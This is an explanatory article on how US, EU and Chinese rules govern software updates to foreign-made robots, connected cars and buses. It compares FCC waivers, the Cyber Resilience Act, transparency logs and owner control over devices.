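The listing would have stopped security fixes for every foreign robot already approved. Makers normally change an approved device under a procedure called a permissive change. A Class I change does not worsen the radio characteristics the maker reported, and generally needs no filing. A Class II change worsens them but keeps the device within legal limits, and the maker has to submit test results. In October 2025 the FCC decided that equipment on the Covered List could no longer use this procedure.

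When the list named particular companies, such as Huawei, the decision affected a limited set of products. Then the FCC began to list whole categories. On 22 December 2025 it added foreign-made drones, and makers could no longer legally patch drones approved years earlier. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology waived the prohibition a month later. It has since granted relief for each new category on the day it was listed.

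| Date (2026) | Devices | What the FCC allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 January | Drones | Class I software updates until 1 January 2027 |
| 23 March | Home routers | Class I software updates until 1 March 2027 |
| 8 May | Drones and home routers | Class I and II software updates until at least 1 January 2029 |
| 28 July | Robots and power inverters | Class I and II software updates until at least 1 January 2029 |
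| 22 October | Intel's factory vehicles | Certain hardware changes for one year |

The FCC's robot waiver, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security patches and anything that keeps the device working, for example with a new operating system. The notice does not specify whether new model weights that teach a robot another task qualify, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect an update. A foreign maker can keep sending Class I updates to robots in American homes, generally without telling the FCC.

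So the waiver leaves the maker with the same power over its devices that the listing treats as a threat. The FCC accepted this because otherwise nobody could repair robots with known flaws. The evidence on robots supports that choice. Researchers have repeatedly shown that strangers can take over unpatched machines. A foreign government could also order a maker to sabotage its robots, but no such case has been documented.

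The waiver still has an end date, and many robots will outlast it. In the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), the office said it would recommend a permanent rule. In July, the Commission asked for comments on such a rule in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), together with a proposal on lists of software and hardware components. It has declined for now to ban software components from listed companies, citing too little evidence, according to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*.

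The Intel waiver was the first to allow hardware changes to robots. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that the FCC kept even the nature of the changes confidential, so other factory owners can't tell whether a similar request would succeed.

### The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars

The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on cars in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bars cars whose automated-driving or connection software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. It extends this ban to connection hardware starting with model year 2030.

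| | FCC listing of robots | Commerce rule on cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What decides | Place of manufacture and cost of components | Supplier's link to China or Russia |
| Start | At once, for new models | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware |
| Firmware | Counts as software | Outside the software ban |
| Software that already exists | Its maker may keep updating approved robots | May stay in new cars if no Chinese- or Russian-controlled company changes it after 17 March 2026 |

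The last row matters most for updates. Commerce lets carmakers keep old Chinese code as long as someone other than the original maker maintains it, because the department wants to end that maker's continuing access. The FCC lets the original maker keep that access. A carmaker can meet Commerce's condition by taking over the code. That is harder for the owner of a finished foreign robot, who usually has neither the source code nor the signing key.

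Commerce's exclusion of firmware also leaves a gap. Firmware runs the small controllers in a car's motors and sensors, which can distort everything the main software does, as the LiDAR experiment showed. The rule also does not apply to vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like Ruter's. Commerce has said it will address commercial vehicles separately.

### Rules for the update process

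Other laws regulate how makers update devices, wherever the maker is based. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers most products with software and a data connection, including robots, but not vehicles or medical devices that have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it, even if the product was already on the market. The remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027.

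From then on, makers must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where possible, they must separate security updates from new functions. Where automatic security updates are suitable, the product must install them by default, and the owner must be able to switch this off or postpone an update. Makers must also draw up a software bill of materials. For serious breaches, authorities can fine them up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

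One requirement goes beyond signature checks by making products protect their programs and settings against changes the *user* has not authorised. Read strictly, this would cover an unwanted change from the maker. Nobody has yet tested that reading, because the requirement does not apply until December 2027. For most products, the makers assess their own compliance.

UN Regulation 156 has governed software updates for all new cars and buses in the EU since July 2024. An authority audits the maker's process for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The maker has to record which software each vehicle type runs, protect updates against tampering, and check whether a change affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the maker has to go back to the authority. Sustainable Bus' *Cybersecurity in connected buses* adds that updates have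 to be traceable and, if necessary, reversible.

Yutong points out that it holds this certificate. The certificate shows that an auditor accepted the company's process, which is evidence against careless updates and outside tampering, but it cannot show that every later update is harmless. The regulation also requires makers to tell drivers what an update is for before installing it, but only the maker knows whether the explanation is true. Volkswagen gave customers a false reason for an update that made its cars better at detecting emissions tests.

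China applies similar technical requirements under a national standard, GB 44496-2024, which has covered new vehicle types since January 2026. China also requires carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with the industry ministry. Under rules from 2022, a carmaker can release a minor update once it is filed. A change to approved safety properties needs supporting evidence, and a change that adds automated driving needs permission. A notice from February 2025 tightened the filing duty and banned carmakers from using updates to conceal defects.

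Filing gives the Chinese state a record of what makers change, which Ruter and the FCC lack. That record would help investigators who suspect a defect. But a regulator that reads a description of a change may not examine the code, and the rules protect drivers in China, not passengers on exported buses.

### Excluding makers by country

Supporters of exclusion argue that no technical check can stop a signer who acts under orders, so buyers should avoid signers whose government they don't trust. Finland's security police say that China constantly tries to create openings for cyber operations against Western countries. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment once did. Replacing equipment costs much more once a country depends on it.

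Excluding foreign signers protects against an order from an excluded government, but not against other causes of a bad update. Russian intelligence got into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company. Exclusion also does nothing about robots already sold, and the American version of the policy can fail to cover a domestic robot with foreign-signed software. A European city could use the same reasoning to reject American robots, and a country that excluded every foreign signer would have few robots to choose from.

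The motives are also mixed. The foundation welcomes a protected market for American manufacturers, and the exemption process rewards companies that build factories. A robotic lawn mower made in the United States is no better protected from its maker than one made in Sweden. Exclusion makes more sense for a few uses, such as military bases or evacuation buses, where losing the whole fleet in one day would be a disaster.

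### Requiring updates that others can check

A second approach applies the same requirements to every maker. Besides signing updates, the maker would publish the hash of every release in a public list that nobody can edit unnoticed, and devices would refuse any file whose hash is not on it. If a government ordered Yutong to send a special version to Oslo alone, that version would either fail to install or have its hash on the list, where others could notice it. Reproducible builds would let an inspector with access to the source code confirm that a released file was built from that code.

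A stronger design requires a second signature from someone outside the maker's control, such as an inspection body in the buyer's country. An order to the maker would then not be enough to change any bus. But the second signer could refuse to sign for political reasons, and would become another target for thieves.

The main objection is that inspection only helps if people understand what they are inspecting. A published hash would not expose a hidden condition like the alleged locks in Newag's trains, because the file can be identical on every device. Model weights are even harder to inspect than code. Small robot makers may also be unable to afford the time and money that checking takes. Even so, a public list would make it hard to secretly send one customer a special file, and investigators would know exactly which version a device had received.

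### Giving owners the final say

Ruter's plan to delay updates gives the owner part of this control without the maker's help. Ruter could use the delay to run its own staged release, installing each update on 10 of its roughly 300 Yutong buses a week before the rest. Like a maker's staged release, this would catch an update that disables buses immediately, but not one set to disable them three months later.

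Full control would mean that the owner can refuse an update, return to an old version, or install other software. Owners also have ordinary reasons to want this: Lower Silesian Railways wanted to choose its own repair workshop, and a researcher may want to replace a robot's walking program. Secure boot can prevent all of these choices unless the device lets the owner add a key after a step that requires physical access.

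The law is unsettled. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. But Newag is suing the hackers who got its trains running, partly for copyright infringement. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and sells it takes on the maker's duties, so a workshop that refits and resells robots would need its own update process.

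The case against owner control is that owners often leave flaws unpatched. Suppose 10,000 robots share a flaw that lets attackers take over 1% of the unpatched ones each day. If 2,000 owners postpone the patch for 90 days, attackers will take over about 1,190 of their robots. If patches install by default and only 200 owners opt out, attackers will take over about 119 in the same period. The Cyber Resilience Act combines automatic installation with an opt-out, which keeps most of the protection and still lets a careful owner refuse.

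An owner's changes can also put other people at risk. Raising the wheeled robot's top speed to 2 metres a second, for example, endangers anyone standing in front of it. Makers can allow free changes to the main software but lock the separate safety controller, so that changing it requires approval from someone other than the owner. This division serves repair shops and researchers well, provided that makers don't also lock parts that have nothing to do with safety.

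### Leaving it to buyers

Some large buyers can protect themselves. Ruter tested its buses, is building firewalls and will set stricter security terms in its next contracts, though no law required it to. Suppliers that want those contracts will have to offer local control. Companies could also compete on update policy, as phone makers do when they promise years of support.

EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that Yutong sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, up 22.49%, and that a Danish review found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to China. The sales figures are weak evidence of the effect of Ruter's test, because the results came out only on 28 October 2025 and cities order buses long before delivery. The 2026 figures will be better evidence.

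The market works badly when buyers can't see what they are buying. Few households can test a robot vacuum in a mine, as Ruter did with its buses. Volkswagen didn't tell customers about the hidden conditions in its cars, and Newag allegedly did the same with its trains. After the sale, a buyer has little leverage, since switching suppliers means replacing the machine. Passengers and bystanders have no contract with the maker. Ruter's test could also help other cities that paid nothing for it, so each city has a reason to wait for another to do the testing.

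A public body could combine these positions by excluding certain makers from its most critical fleets, requiring checkable updates from the rest, and inspecting updates before installing them. Households can't inspect updates themselves, so they depend much more on rules that apply before a device is sold.

### When support ends

A maker can also exercise power by ending support. Five years of guaranteed updates is short for a machine that may work for ten or more. A foreign robot in the United States could lose its updates on 1 January 2029 even if its maker is willing to provide them. After the last update, newly found flaws go unfixed. If the robot needs the maker's cloud service, it may also lose functions when the servers shut down.

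The signing key still exists after the maker ends support. If the maker goes bankrupt, whoever buys its assets may get the key and the ability to change every robot that is still connected. Deleting the key prevents this, but then nobody can send the robots a software fix.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to state at the time of purchase when support will end. Its preamble suggests that when support ends, they consider releasing the source code, either to the public or to a company that will take over the security work. A robot with secure boot will reject anything the new maintainer builds, so source code alone is not enough. The maker's last signed update would also have to let each owner register a new key by physical means and leave the safety controller's own check in place. The maker has to prepare that update while it still has engineers and a working key, so a buyer should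 ask for it in the purchase contract.
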